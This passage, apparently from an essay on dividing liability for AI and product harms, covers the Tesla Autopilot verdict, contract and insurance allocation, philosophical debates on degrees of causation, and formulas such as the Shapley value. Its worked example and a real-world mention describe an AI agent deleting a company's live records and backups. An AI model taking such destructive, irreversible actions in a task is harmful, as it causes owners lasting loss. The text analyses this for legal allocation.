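McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family for an undisclosed sum. Angulo and the family's case against Tesla went to trial only on strict liability, according to a brief by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group supporting Tesla's appeal. The claimants argued that the car was defective because it lacked a restriction keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also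 argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports that their lawyers also criticised the name "Autopilot" for exaggerating what the system could do.

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, although McGee was no longer a defendant. It valued the loss to Benavides's estate at $59 million and Angulo's loss at $70 million, according to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most such claims in 2006, so Tesla owed only 33% of each sum, or $42.57 million in total ($19.47 million and $23.1 million). McGee's 67% came to $86.4 million, and the claimants have only what he paid in the settlement to cover it. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million, less any credit for McGee's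 payment.

If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla himself, he would have recovered nothing in most states under the same percentages. Marquette points out that drivers are the usual victims of fatal Autopilot crashes, so the verdict is a poor guide to what Tesla would owe in a typical case.

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The court did not reduce this sum to reflect Tesla's 33% share of responsibility, so Tesla's total bill is $242.57 million, almost twice the whole loss.

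Tesla's 33% share of responsibility may still limit the punitive damages. Florida generally caps these at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that the cap should depend on the compensatory damages awarded against it, which were $42.57 million. The cap would then be $127.7 million, cutting the $200 million punitive award by $72.3 million. If the cap is instead based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it would be $387 million and the award would stand. On Tesla's reading, the full award would also have been allowed if the jury had found Tesla 52% responsible.

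Tesla refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected its request to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's findings and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that the car was not defective and that Tesla had no duty to warn drivers of an obvious danger. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla. Florida law judges a product by the knowledge available when it was made, and the Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane can make a car stop for things that aren't there, and that manufacturers will leave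 out helpful technology if one safety feature exposes them to liability for lacking others.

The Washington Legal Foundation contests only the punitive damages. It argues that Florida law rules them out in a strict-liability case where the manufacturer met industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse or was less to blame than someone else. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeal court had rejected punitive damages against Tesla over another Autopilot crash. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least apply the cap to Tesla's share, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

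The claimants don't deny that McGee was careless. O'Kane (2025) reported in *Tesla challenges $243 million verdict in Autopilot death trial* that their lawyers have called it a case of shared responsibility. One of them, Adam Boumel, told Insurance Journal that Tesla put Autopilot on the roads before it was ready and safe. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, says the judge let the jury consider punitive damages because of evidence about Tesla's marketing. In October 2025 the judge also sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist.

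Tesla's claim that McGee was the only cause seems weak. Cameras that watch the driver exist because drivers get distracted, much as the barrier in *Derdiarian* should have been there because cars sometimes leave the road. Tesla's objection to judging a 2019 car by later standards and its point about the accelerator are stronger. The main factual dispute is whether McGee would have looked away for so long if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road. If he would have, the missing restriction made no difference to how long he looked away. The Chamber listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and no ruling appears in news coverage up to November.

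### How contracts and insurance move the loss

Companies that deal with each other can agree in advance to depart from the court's percentages. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, examined such agreements in a statement on unintended AI harms, published in final form in July 2026. The statement describes contract as generally the "primary basis" for allocating liability within an AI supply chain, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), and concludes that English law needs no special regime for AI. It does not bind the courts, but it is a good indication of where English judges are likely to start.

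In the worked accident, with all three parties solvent and jointly liable, an indemnity clause in the developer's terms might require the deployer to cover any claim that outsiders bring against the developer. Unless a statute voids the clause, the deployer then pays the developer's $200,000 as well as its own share, for a total of $700,000. If the deployer is insolvent, the developer cannot collect on the indemnity and again bears $400,000.

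A liability cap limits what one party owes another. Suppose the deployer's contract with the operator caps the deployer's liability, including any contribution, at $50,000. If the owner collects all the damages from the operator, the operator recovers $200,000 from the developer and $50,000 from the deployer.

| Contract term | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Operator bears |
|---|---|---|---|
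| None | $200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Deployer indemnifies developer | $0 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Deployer's liability to operator capped at $50,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $750,000 |

The cap doesn't protect the deployer if the owner sues it directly, because the owner never agreed to the cap. The deployer would pay the owner and recover only the other parties' $500,000. For full protection, the deployer would also need an indemnity from the operator.

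The deployer is often in the weakest position of the three. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes a "squeezed middle" of application developers who cannot recover from the model's developer what they owe their own customers. If a deployer accepts liability to its customer of up to $500,000 but the developer's terms cap recovery at $100,000, the deployer can lose $400,000 on a failure caused entirely by the model.

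Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* reports that suppliers of standardised AI products still commonly disclaim responsibility for outputs and leave the customer responsible for how it uses them. Where AI forms part of a service, customers increasingly demand testing, accuracy standards and real remedies. The law firm recommends making each side responsible for what it controls. It suggests a general liability cap for ordinary defects, perhaps higher caps for breaches of confidentiality or data protection, and exclusions for losses that the customer caused by altering the product or skipping an agreed safeguard. This is sensible, but it would not settle the accident in the worked example, because the operator and the deployer each skipped a precaution and each could cite the other's obligations under the contract.

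Insurance can fill the gap that an insolvent party leaves. If the deployer had held a policy covering the deletion, the insurer would have paid the deployer's $500,000 share and the other two would have owed only their own. If the policy excluded the loss, the other two would have to cover the shortfall, although neither chose the policy's wording. Law360's *AI chatbot liability gaps in UK professional indemnity and cyber insurance* (2025) warns that British policies covering negligent advice typically don't pay when a chatbot gives a customer false information. Lawyers attribute this to standard exclusions that insurers introduced to limit their losses from cyber incidents, which can also exclude losses from AI.

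Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) points out that one defect in a widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer that covers many deployers of the same model therefore can't count on most of them avoiding claims in a given year. Clyde & Co suggests separate AI policies, or special terms added to existing ones.

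### People outside the contract

A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. Benavides and Angulo had bought nothing from Tesla, so no term McGee accepted with his car could reduce what Tesla owed them. They did not have to read Autopilot's warnings either, though the warnings were still relevant to whether the car was defective and how much blame McGee deserved.

The taskforce expects English courts to decide most claims by outsiders under the law of negligence. It considers careless users and developers of specialised applications more likely to be liable than developers of general-purpose models, whose uses are harder to foresee. But it thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what a system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The developer in the worked accident would struggle to rely on that exception, given its test results.

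Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) describe the taskforce's example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, because it owes the patient a duty that it cannot delegate. It can seek contribution from the developer afterwards, but its contract may limit that claim. Such a limit would cost the trust money but wouldn't reduce the patient's compensation.

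Someone who suffers a purely financial loss can be worse off outside the contract than bound by it. According to the draft statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, English law imposes no liability for economic harm without a "special relationship", which usually involves a contract. The owner of the deleted records presumably has a contract only with the client firm that held them, and that contract may contain its own cap, say $100,000.

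If an English court found that the developer owed the owner a duty anyway, the developer could pay for a cap it never agreed to. Because the deployer is insolvent, the owner could collect the full $1,000,000 from the developer. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 limits the operator's contribution to what the operator could have owed the owner, so the developer would recover $100,000 and bear the other $900,000, despite having only 20% of the fault. If the court found no duty, the owner would collect $100,000 from the operator and nothing from anyone else.

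## Whether causal responsibility comes in degrees

Suppose two factories discharge the same pollutant into a lake. One releases 60 tonnes and the other 40. Every tonne does $10,000 of damage, so the total is $1,000,000. Without the first factory, the damage would have been $600,000 lower, and without the second, it would have been $400,000 lower. The first factory therefore caused 60% of the damage. Anyone who measured the discharges would reach that figure, whatever they thought of the owners' conduct.

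No measurement gives such a figure in version A of the worked accident. Avoiding any one of the three failures would have saved all the records, so the developer, the deployer and the operator each account for 100% of the loss, for a total of 300%. Dividing each figure by three gives 33%, but the only reason to divide is to make the total 100%. In version B, the same method gives the developer 100% and the other two nothing. These figures total 100%, but the deployer and the operator were also causes under the NESS test.

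### Causes that add and causes that interact

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a biologist's essay first published in 1974, illustrates the difference with two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, one can count the bricks each man laid. But if one man lays the bricks and the other only prepares the mortar, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be a senseless way to measure their shares of the work. Lewontin held that when causes interact like this, it is "conceptually impossible" to put a number on each one's contribution to a particular event.

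Several causes can act at once without interacting. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010) gives the example of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Physicists can calculate each force from its own law and then add the two, so it makes sense to ask which contributed more.

For the factories, both the tonnes and the damage have to add up. Throughout the table, the factories discharge 60 and 40 tonnes and the total damage is $1,000,000, but the lake's reaction to the pollutant varies.

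| How the lake reacts | Damage from first factory alone | Damage from second factory alone | Avoided by removing first | Avoided by removing second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of damage per tonne | $600,000 | $400,000 | 60% | 40% |
| Damage rises with the square of the tonnage | $360,000 | $160,000 | 84% | 64% |
| All the fish die at 80 tonnes | $0 | $0 | 100% | 100% |
| All the fish die at 30 tonnes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

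In the second lake, the damage each factory would have done alone adds up to $520,000. The other $480,000 arises only because they discharged together, and no test of the water could assign it to one of them. In the third lake, which resembles version A, all of the damage arises this way. In the fourth, the fish would have died even if either one of the factories had not discharged.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they ask what share of a disease comes from each of its causes. In Kenneth Rothman's 1976 component-cause model, a case of disease occurs when a full set of factors comes together. Epidemiologists often draw the set as a pie in which every slice is necessary. Version A is a single pie with a slice for each party's failure. Version B has two pies, one for each sufficient set under the NESS test, and both were complete when the accident happened.

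Suppose a regulator studied 100 accidental deletions by AI agents, each of which would not have happened without failures by two parties. In 40, the parties were the developer and the deployer, in 35 the developer and the operator, and in 25 the deployer and the operator. Careful developers would have prevented 75 of the accidents, careful deployers 65 and careful operators 60. These figures would help the regulator decide where to require precautions first. They can't be used as shares of a bill, because they count each accident twice and so add up to 200.

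Lewontin's main target was a statistical way around the problem. Nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes, so geneticists ask how much of the variation in height across a population goes with variation in genes. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on the population. Suppose a thousand firms run agents built on the flawed model, all on version A's storage system. If no deployer requires confirmation and half of the operators leave a password exposed, the operators' conduct explains all of the difference between firms that lose records and those that don't. If instead every operator leaves a password exposed and half of the agents lack a confirmation step, the deployers' conduct explains all of it, even though each deletion happens in exactly the same way in both populations.

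Using such figures to choose a remedy would also be a mistake. In the first population, the deployers' conduct explains none of the variation, but adding a confirmation step everywhere would prevent every loss. Lewontin made the same point about inherited disease. Even when a trait is entirely heritable in a population, in the geneticists' technical sense, a simple change in the environment can alter it completely.

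### The argument against shares of causation

The argument runs as follows. A party has a percentage share in causing a harm only if its contribution is separable from the others', so that someone could in principle measure each contribution and add them up. The joint causes of an indivisible injury make no separable contributions, so no party has a percentage share in causing it.

The second premise is close to a definition, but people can be wrong about which injuries are indivisible. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, imagine a company that goes bankrupt after one director's actions lose it $1,000,000 and another's lose it $100,000. The bankruptcy is a single event, but the losses that led to it are easy to separate. Baron and colleagues distinguish how much harm someone caused from how much someone caused the harm,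 and the first can often be calculated.

The loss from the deletion of PocketOS's live database and backups is partly divisible in this way. If the cloud provider had kept the backups elsewhere, the company would still have had an outage and restoration costs, so the storage arrangement made no difference to that part of the loss. The rest needed both the deletion and the storage arrangement, and is as indivisible as the loss in version A.

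Philosophers who believe in degrees of causation reject the first premise. Michael Moore, whom Baron and colleagues quote, thinks that causation is a matter of degree and that the law need only "draw the line for liability somewhere on the scale of causal contribution". Alex Kaiserman instead thinks that an event either is or isn't one of the causes of a harm, but that some causes can contribute more than others. Similarly, two people can surround a tree together although neither surrounds it alone, and one of them may still contribute more to the surrounding.

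Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, concludes from this that a defendant should be liable for a loss only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to causing it. This principle would have an awkward result in the worked accident, where the storage system's rule also helped to cause the loss but was nobody's wrongdoing. If the rule has a share of the causation, the three careless parties together owe less than $1,000,000, and the blameless owner of the records bears the rest.

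### Too many ways to measure

Much of the recent debate comes from the ethics of war. Some philosophers hold that civilians are not legitimate targets because they contribute so little to an unjust war. This defence depends on an account of what "so little" means, which Beebee and Kaiserman (2020) offered in *Causal contribution in war*. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, argues that no such account can succeed because at least two equally good ways to measure a contribution conflict with each other.

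Sartorio's example is a bean dish flavoured with cilantro. The black beans make up most of the dish but could be swapped for other beans, while the cilantro is a small ingredient that nothing can replace. The beans contributed more if the bigger contribution is the one closer to being sufficient for the result, but the cilantro contributed more if it is the one closer to being necessary. Sartorio thinks there is no answer to which contributed more overall.

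The conflict affects the worked accident too. Suppose that 10% of developers release a model with this flaw, 50% of deployers leave out the confirmation step, and 20% of operators leave a password exposed, all independently. In version A, each failure was fully necessary, so a measure of necessity gives the three parties equal shares. One way to measure sufficiency is to take one failure as given and calculate how likely the loss is if the other two occur at their usual rates. The chance is 10% (50% of 20%) given the developer's failure, 2% given the deployer's, and 5% given the operator's. Scaled to add up to 100%, these figures give the developer a share of about 59%, the deployer 12%, and the operator 29%.

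| Measure, version A | Developer | Deployer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | $333,333 | $333,333 | $333,333 |
| Sufficiency | $588,000 | $118,000 | $294,000 |

The measure of sufficiency assigns a smaller share of responsibility to parties whose carelessness is common. If 90% of deployers left out the confirmation step instead of 50%, the deployer's share would fall from 12% to 7%, even though its conduct and its effect on the records would be the same. A measure that lowers a company's share because its competitors are careless is hard to accept as a basis for liability.

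Baron and colleagues list several other measures. Moore's gives the most weight to the cause closest in time to the harm. It would rank the operator highest if the operator was the last of the three to act carelessly. Another measure counts how many of the sufficient sets that produced the harm included a given cause. In version B, it would rank the developer highest, because the developer's failure belonged to both sets.

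Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, finds a similar conflict in two murder cases. In the first, two assassins who don't know about each other each fire a bullet that would have killed the victim by itself. In the second, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit. One can argue that each assassin is more responsible in the first case, because each did enough to kill the victim. One can also argue that each is more responsible in the second, because either could have saved the victim by not firing. Bernstein finds it plausible that people are responsible in proportion to their causal contribution but sees no principled way to choose between these two ways of measuring it.

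Whichever idea one chooses, the assassins' shares depend on how tough the victim was, which they didn't know and couldn't control. Bernstein calls this "proportionality luck". The rule in the storage system is the same kind of luck for the deployer and the operator. If their shares should follow causation, those shares must differ between versions A and B. Anyone who finds that unfair has a reason to base the shares on conduct instead.

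### Whether one overall ranking is possible

Baron and colleagues use a theorem about voting, proved by the economist Kenneth Arrow, to argue against combining the different measures into one, as a defender of degrees might propose. In their version, each measure takes the place of a voter and supplies a ranking of the causes. The method of combining these rankings must work for any set of rankings, place one cause above another if it ranks higher on every measure, compare two causes without regard to how a third is ranked, and not let any single measure always determine the result. Arrow proved that no method of producing a complete and consistent ranking can meet all four conditions when there are three or more things to rank.

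Ranking the parties by a majority of measures can produce a circle, with nobody at the top. Suppose one measure ranks the developer first, the operator second and the deployer third. Another ranks the operator first, the deployer second and the developer third, and a third ranks the deployer first, the developer second and the operator third. Two of the three measures then put the developer above the operator, two put the operator above the deployer, and two put the deployer above the developer.

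The theorem is less damaging if the measures give comparable numbers as well as rankings, because one can then average the numbers. But someone has to choose the weights. A jury that weighted the two measures in the table equally would charge the developer about $461,000, and one that relied on sufficiency alone would charge it $588,000, though neither would have made a mistake about the accident.

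Some philosophers deny that the conflict between measures counts against degrees of causation. *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (Goh 2023) defends degrees against Sartorio. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg 2026) argues that degrees can exist and be useful without a single correct way to measure them. If a diabetic's blood sugar falls too low one morning, the causes may include an insulin dose, breakfast and exercise the day before. The patient needs to know which mattered most to decide what to change next time. Several measures may help with that, and nobody has to divide a fixed sum among the causes.

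People also seem to think of causes in degrees. Baron and colleagues suggest that when participants in experiments choose a point in the middle of a scale, they may only be expressing doubt about whether something was a cause at all. Illari and colleagues respond with an experiment that Baron and colleagues cite, which described businesses dumping waste and varied the number of businesses. Participants rated each business as less of a cause when there were more of them, but they were no less confident in their ratings. Some were completely confident that something was a weak cause. This is good evidence that the middle ratings express more than doubt.

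These judgements follow regular patterns. If winning a prize requires both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause, because it was less likely. If either would have been enough and both happen, they rate the heads, the likelier event, as more of a cause. In version A, jurors who think this way would assign more responsibility to an unusual failure than to a common one, which roughly matches the measure of sufficiency. They might not notice that they were judging how rare the failure was.

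The debate is therefore less relevant to courts than it first appears. Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causation cannot set degrees of moral responsibility. Unlike a patient, who can use several measures at once, a court needs one set of figures that adds up to 100%. The first premise of the argument was too strong, because one can grade joint causes without separating their contributions. But nobody has given a reason to prefer one of these measures for dividing damages.

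Baron and colleagues add that courts do not need degrees of causation. If the developer is "more of a cause" because its failure was more necessary for the harm, a court can cite that fact directly. They also change the bankruptcy example so that the director who lost $1,000,000 was only mildly careless and the one who lost $100,000 took out unauthorised loans. The second director now seems more to blame, although no measure of causation obviously ranks that director as the greater cause.

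### The legal dispute over probabilities

Legal scholars had a similar argument in the 1980s. Mario Rizzo and Frank Arnold proposed in 1980 that courts compare causes by how likely each wrong was to bring about the harm. This approach is attractive for AI because developers can test how often a model misbehaves with and without a given safeguard.

However, probabilities interact in the same way as factories. Suppose a flawed model alone creates a 20% chance of a serious deletion, a missing safeguard alone creates a 10% chance, and the two together create a 50% chance. Twenty percentage points of the risk come only from the combination. The developer's share is 60% if those points are split equally and 67% if they are split in proportion to the separate risks. The probabilities give no reason to prefer either method. In version A, no failure creates any risk without the other two, so the division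 of responsibility depends entirely on the method chosen.

David Kaye and Mikel Aickin published a critical comment on the proposal in 1984. Richard Wright, who developed the NESS test, objected more fundamentally that liability depends on the harm a wrong did rather than the probability that it would do harm. A model that deletes data in one task out of a thousand is as much a cause of the deletions it carries out as a model that deletes data in every second task. The first model's maker may be less to blame, but blame is a separate question from causation.

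Wright also defended joint and several liability in 1988, on the traditional ground that each defendant caused the whole of an indivisible injury. On this view, the percentages only compare the defendants with one another. A developer with a 20% share would still have caused the whole deletion, so it can't object that paying the full award makes it pay for damage that others did. It can instead claim contribution from the others.

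In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld was more hopeful about comparing causes. He separated several meanings of the statement that one cause was more important than another, and proposed combining two of them for use in court. His proposal would at least tell jurors what they were comparing, but it would still need a reason for choosing those two meanings.

### Three readings of "33% responsible"

The jury in *Benavides* found Tesla 33% responsible for the Key Largo crash and the driver, George McGee, 67% responsible. If the crash needed both the car's defects and McGee's inattention, then by the argument above each was a cause of the whole crash. In that case the percentages can't be shares of causation, with Tesla causing a third of a death.

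Part of the harm might still have been separable. Suppose that automatic braking would not have prevented the crash but would have slowed the car enough that Dillon Angulo escaped with a broken leg. He would then have broken his leg with or without the braking, and the missing feature would account only for his more serious injuries. To support a percentage of this kind, a claimant would need to reconstruct what would have happened without each failure, and the separate reductions in harm would have to add up to the whole. If an AI agent deleted files, the equivalent evidence would be a log linking particular files to particular permissions.

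The figure makes more sense as a comparison of culpability. The argument against shares of causation doesn't apply to this reading, because carelessness comes in degrees. This comparison requires evidence of what each party knew, how serious and likely the danger was, and how easily the party could have avoided it. In the example accident, that evidence would include the developer's test results, the deployer's reasons for leaving out the confirmation step, and the warning that the operator ignored.

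Such evidence supports a ranking better than it supports a number. A split of 67 to 33 implies that McGee was about twice as culpable as Tesla, but this can't be checked because culpability has no unit of measurement. Each party's percentage also depends on which other parties the jury considers. If the jury had added a road authority and thought it exactly as culpable as Tesla, Tesla's share would have fallen from 33% to about 25%, even though its conduct would have been the same. Because the claim rested on strict liability, the claimants never had to prove that Tesla was careless.

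Baron and colleagues' argument about combining measures also threatens this reading, because culpability depends on knowledge, danger and the cost of precautions. They reply that people don't usually combine the different kinds of responsibility into one overall verdict. But jurors must do something very similar when they fill in a verdict form, which is why the two juries imagined earlier could assign such different shares on the same facts.

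On the remaining reading, 33% is the share of the damages that Tesla must pay. The majority in *Daly* came close to this reading when it preferred the term "allocation of loss". A rule for dividing damages cannot be true or false, so the argument does not apply to it, but the rule does need a justification. For example, the two factories could split the cost of the dead fish 60 to 40 by tonnage, even in the lake where the fish die at 80 tonnes. Nobody could have discovered that the first factory caused 60% of the deaths, but the split could be justified because tonnage is easy to measure and both factories would know in advance what they would owe.

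Such a rule can be judged by how it works in practice, including whether different people who apply it to the same facts reach the same figure. Jurors' percentages do badly on this test, given how widely Votruba's participants disagreed about a single car accident. Formulas such as the Shapley value and the degree of responsibility do better, because everyone who applies the same formula to the same description of the accident gets the same result. However, picking a formula still means choosing between measures.

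## Formulas that compute each party's share

To divide the $1,000,000 by formula, someone must first describe the accident in a form that allows calculation. Computer scientists often use a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and the equations that connect them. The example accident needs four variables, one for each party's failure and one for the loss. Each variable equals 1 if the failure or loss happened and 0 if it did not. In version A, the loss equals 1 only if all three failures equal 1. In version B, the loss equals 1 if the developer's failure and at least one of the other two failures equal 1.

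To find out what would have happened if the operator had removed the password, one sets the operator's variable to 0, leaves the other two failures unchanged and recalculates the loss. Unlike the but-for test, which changes only one variable at a time, more elaborate measures change several together and so can handle cases like version B.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference. But if five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) uses this idea to define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6, and each winning voter in a 6–5 election has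 a degree of 1. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

In version A, each of the three failures is already decisive, so each party has a degree of 1. In version B, the developer again has a degree of 1. The deployer's failure becomes decisive only after one other change, removing the password, so its degree is 1/2. The operator's degree is 1/2 for the same reason. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), this measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

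The formula calculates each party's degree separately, so the degrees are not shares of a fixed total. They add up to 3 in version A and 2 in version B. Dividing each degree by their sum would give 1/3 each in version A, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in version B. But *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that the degree was designed to be comparable across models, and rescaling destroys that property. The developer was equally decisive in both versions, yet its rescaled figure rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

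Chockler and Halpern also suggest giving the factors weights. If the deployer's failure has a weight of 50 and the operator's a weight of 30, the deployer's degree in version B becomes 50/80, or 0.625, and the operator's becomes 0.375. Weights have no effect in version A, because each party is already decisive without any other change. The same problem arises in their own example, where two people dump 900 and 100 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999 pounds, and it collapses. Chockler and Halpern give both people a degree of 1/2 and expect weights to make their degrees differ. But each load was decisive by their definition, so both people have a degree of 1 with or without weights.

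The degree of responsibility ignores what anyone knew. To account for knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given its beliefs before it acted. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds a live bullet, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

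Suppose, as before, that 10% of developers release a model with this flaw, 50% of deployers leave out the confirmation step and 20% of operators leave a password exposed. Each party knows its own conduct but only these rates for the others. In version B, the deployer's omission does harm only if the model is flawed, and the chance of that is 10%. In 80% of those cases the operator is careful and the deployer's degree of responsibility is 1. In the other 20% it is 1/2. The deployer's degree of blame is therefore 0.10 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2), or 0.09.

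| Party | Responsibility, version A | Responsibility, version B | Blame, version A | Blame, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Deployer | 1 | 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Operator | 1 | 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.075 |

The deployer has half as much responsibility in version B as in version A but more than four times as much blame. Its omission was more dangerous in version B, because the omission and a flawed model were together enough to cause a loss.

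These figures depend on which beliefs one uses. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure bears no blame for a patient's death if we use his actual beliefs, but a lot if we use the beliefs he should have had. If a competent deployer would have tested the model and found the flaw, the 10% becomes 100%, and the deployer's blame rises to 0.20 in version A and 0.90 in version B. Chockler and Halpern leave lawyers to argue over which beliefs a court should use.

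### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a formula in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves together. Applied to an accident, the calculation starts with all the parties being careful and makes them careless one at a time. Each party is assigned the damage added when it becomes careless. The calculation is repeated for every possible order, and a party's share is the average of the amounts it was assigned.

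| Order in which the parties become careless | Who pays in version A | Who pays in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, deployer, operator | Operator | Deployer |
| Developer, operator, deployer | Deployer | Operator |
| Deployer, developer, operator | Operator | Developer |
| Deployer, operator, developer | Developer | Developer |
| Operator, developer, deployer | Deployer | Developer |
| Operator, deployer, developer | Developer | Developer |

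In version A, each party pays in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 1/3, or $333,333. In version B, the developer pays in four orders and the other two parties pay in one each. The developer's share is therefore 2/3, or $666,667, and each of the others has a share of 1/6, or $166,667.

Shapley shares always add up to the whole loss. In every order of adding the parties, the damage goes from $0 to $1,000,000, and each increase is assigned to exactly one party. The payments therefore total $1,000,000 in every order, and so do their averages, which are the Shapley shares.

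The main argument for the formula is that it alone satisfies four conditions, called axioms. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (2021) explains them for companies that fixed prices together and owe their customers compensation. The payments must add up to the full damage (efficiency). Two companies whose membership of the cartel had identical effects must pay the same (symmetry), and a company whose membership never made any difference must pay nothing (the null player axiom). The division must not depend on the currency or on whether a court handles several losses together or separately (linearity). In *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, Napel and Welter (2022) found that dividing damages by market share is simpler but typically fails to reflect the companies' relative responsibility.

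These conditions are easy to accept for a cartel, but symmetry is harder to accept in a negligence case. Because the basic formula measures only what each party's failure added to the damage, it requires equal payments in version A even if one party ignored a warning and another made an innocent-looking mistake.

### Applying the Shapley value to liability

*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the formula to accidents where the but-for test fails. In one example, three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, and 75 units are enough to kill the fish. One firm pours 50 units and the others pour 30 each. The fish die if the largest polluter and either of the others discharge their chemicals, so the case has the same structure as version B and the Shapley shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Dividing responsibility by quantity would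 give about 45%, 27% and 27%.

Another of their examples is a bridge that collapses under a train. One person had left a load on it heavy enough to bring it down alone, and two others had left smaller loads that would have been enough together. The heavy load was sufficient for the collapse but not necessary, whereas the larger polluter was necessary for the harm but not sufficient. The Shapley value gives the larger polluter and the owner of the heavy load 2/3 each. The degree of responsibility gives the polluter 1 and the owner only 1/2, because it measures how close a factor was to being necessary. The Shapley value treats necessity and sufficiency alike. That settles Sartorio's conflict between them, but it does not show that treating them alike is correct.

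Ferey and Dehez propose the result as a benchmark for contribution claims. They aim for a fair division after the harm has happened and leave incentives to other economists.

In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) use a weighted version of the Shapley value to include fault. They argue that this version corresponds to the American Restatement's two steps, which divide damage by causation where possible and then by responsibility. The calculation first finds how much damage each combination of parties adds beyond what its smaller combinations would do. It then splits each amount among the members of that combination in proportion to their weights.

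Suppose the weights are the fault shares from the earlier verdict, 20% for the developer, 50% for the deployer and 30% for the operator. In version A, only the combination of all three causes any damage, so the formula returns the same percentages and adds nothing to the jury's verdict.

In version B, the developer and deployer together would have caused $1,000,000 of damage, and so would the developer and operator together. These amounts add up to $2,000,000, but the loss was only $1,000,000, so the combination of all three is assigned minus $1,000,000 to bring the total back to the actual loss.

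| Party | Developer and deployer | Developer and operator | All three | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (20%) | $285,714 | $400,000 | −$200,000 | $485,714 |
| Deployer (50%) | $714,286 | – | −$500,000 | $214,286 |
| Operator (30%) | – | $600,000 | −$300,000 | $300,000 |

The deployer was the most at fault and pays the least, a result that a court could not defend. When either of two parties' failures would have completed the harm, as in version B, the weighted formula always assigns the smaller share to the party more at fault.

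Ferey and Dehez, however, mainly had in mind successive accidents, such as a road accident followed by a surgeon's mistake that makes the injury worse. In these cases, no combination of parties receives a negative amount (Dehez 2015, *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*), so the weights work as expected and a party with more fault pays more.

In version B, the Shapley value also fails a fairness test from *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013). The paper calls a judgment acceptable if no group of defendants can object to it, which requires every group to pay at least the damage it would have done by itself. The developer and deployer would have destroyed all the records without the operator, so together they must pay everything and the operator nothing. The developer and operator would also have destroyed all the records without the deployer, so the deployer must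 pay nothing either. The only acceptable judgment therefore charges the developer the full $1,000,000, which is the but-for result that the Shapley value was supposed to improve on.

### Rules for blaming agents that act together

Similar questions arise when several software agents make a series of decisions together and do worse than they could have. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared ways to divide the blame for such a shortfall. Besides efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition, which they call invariance, they consider several other properties:

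- validity: the total blame never exceeds the shortfall;
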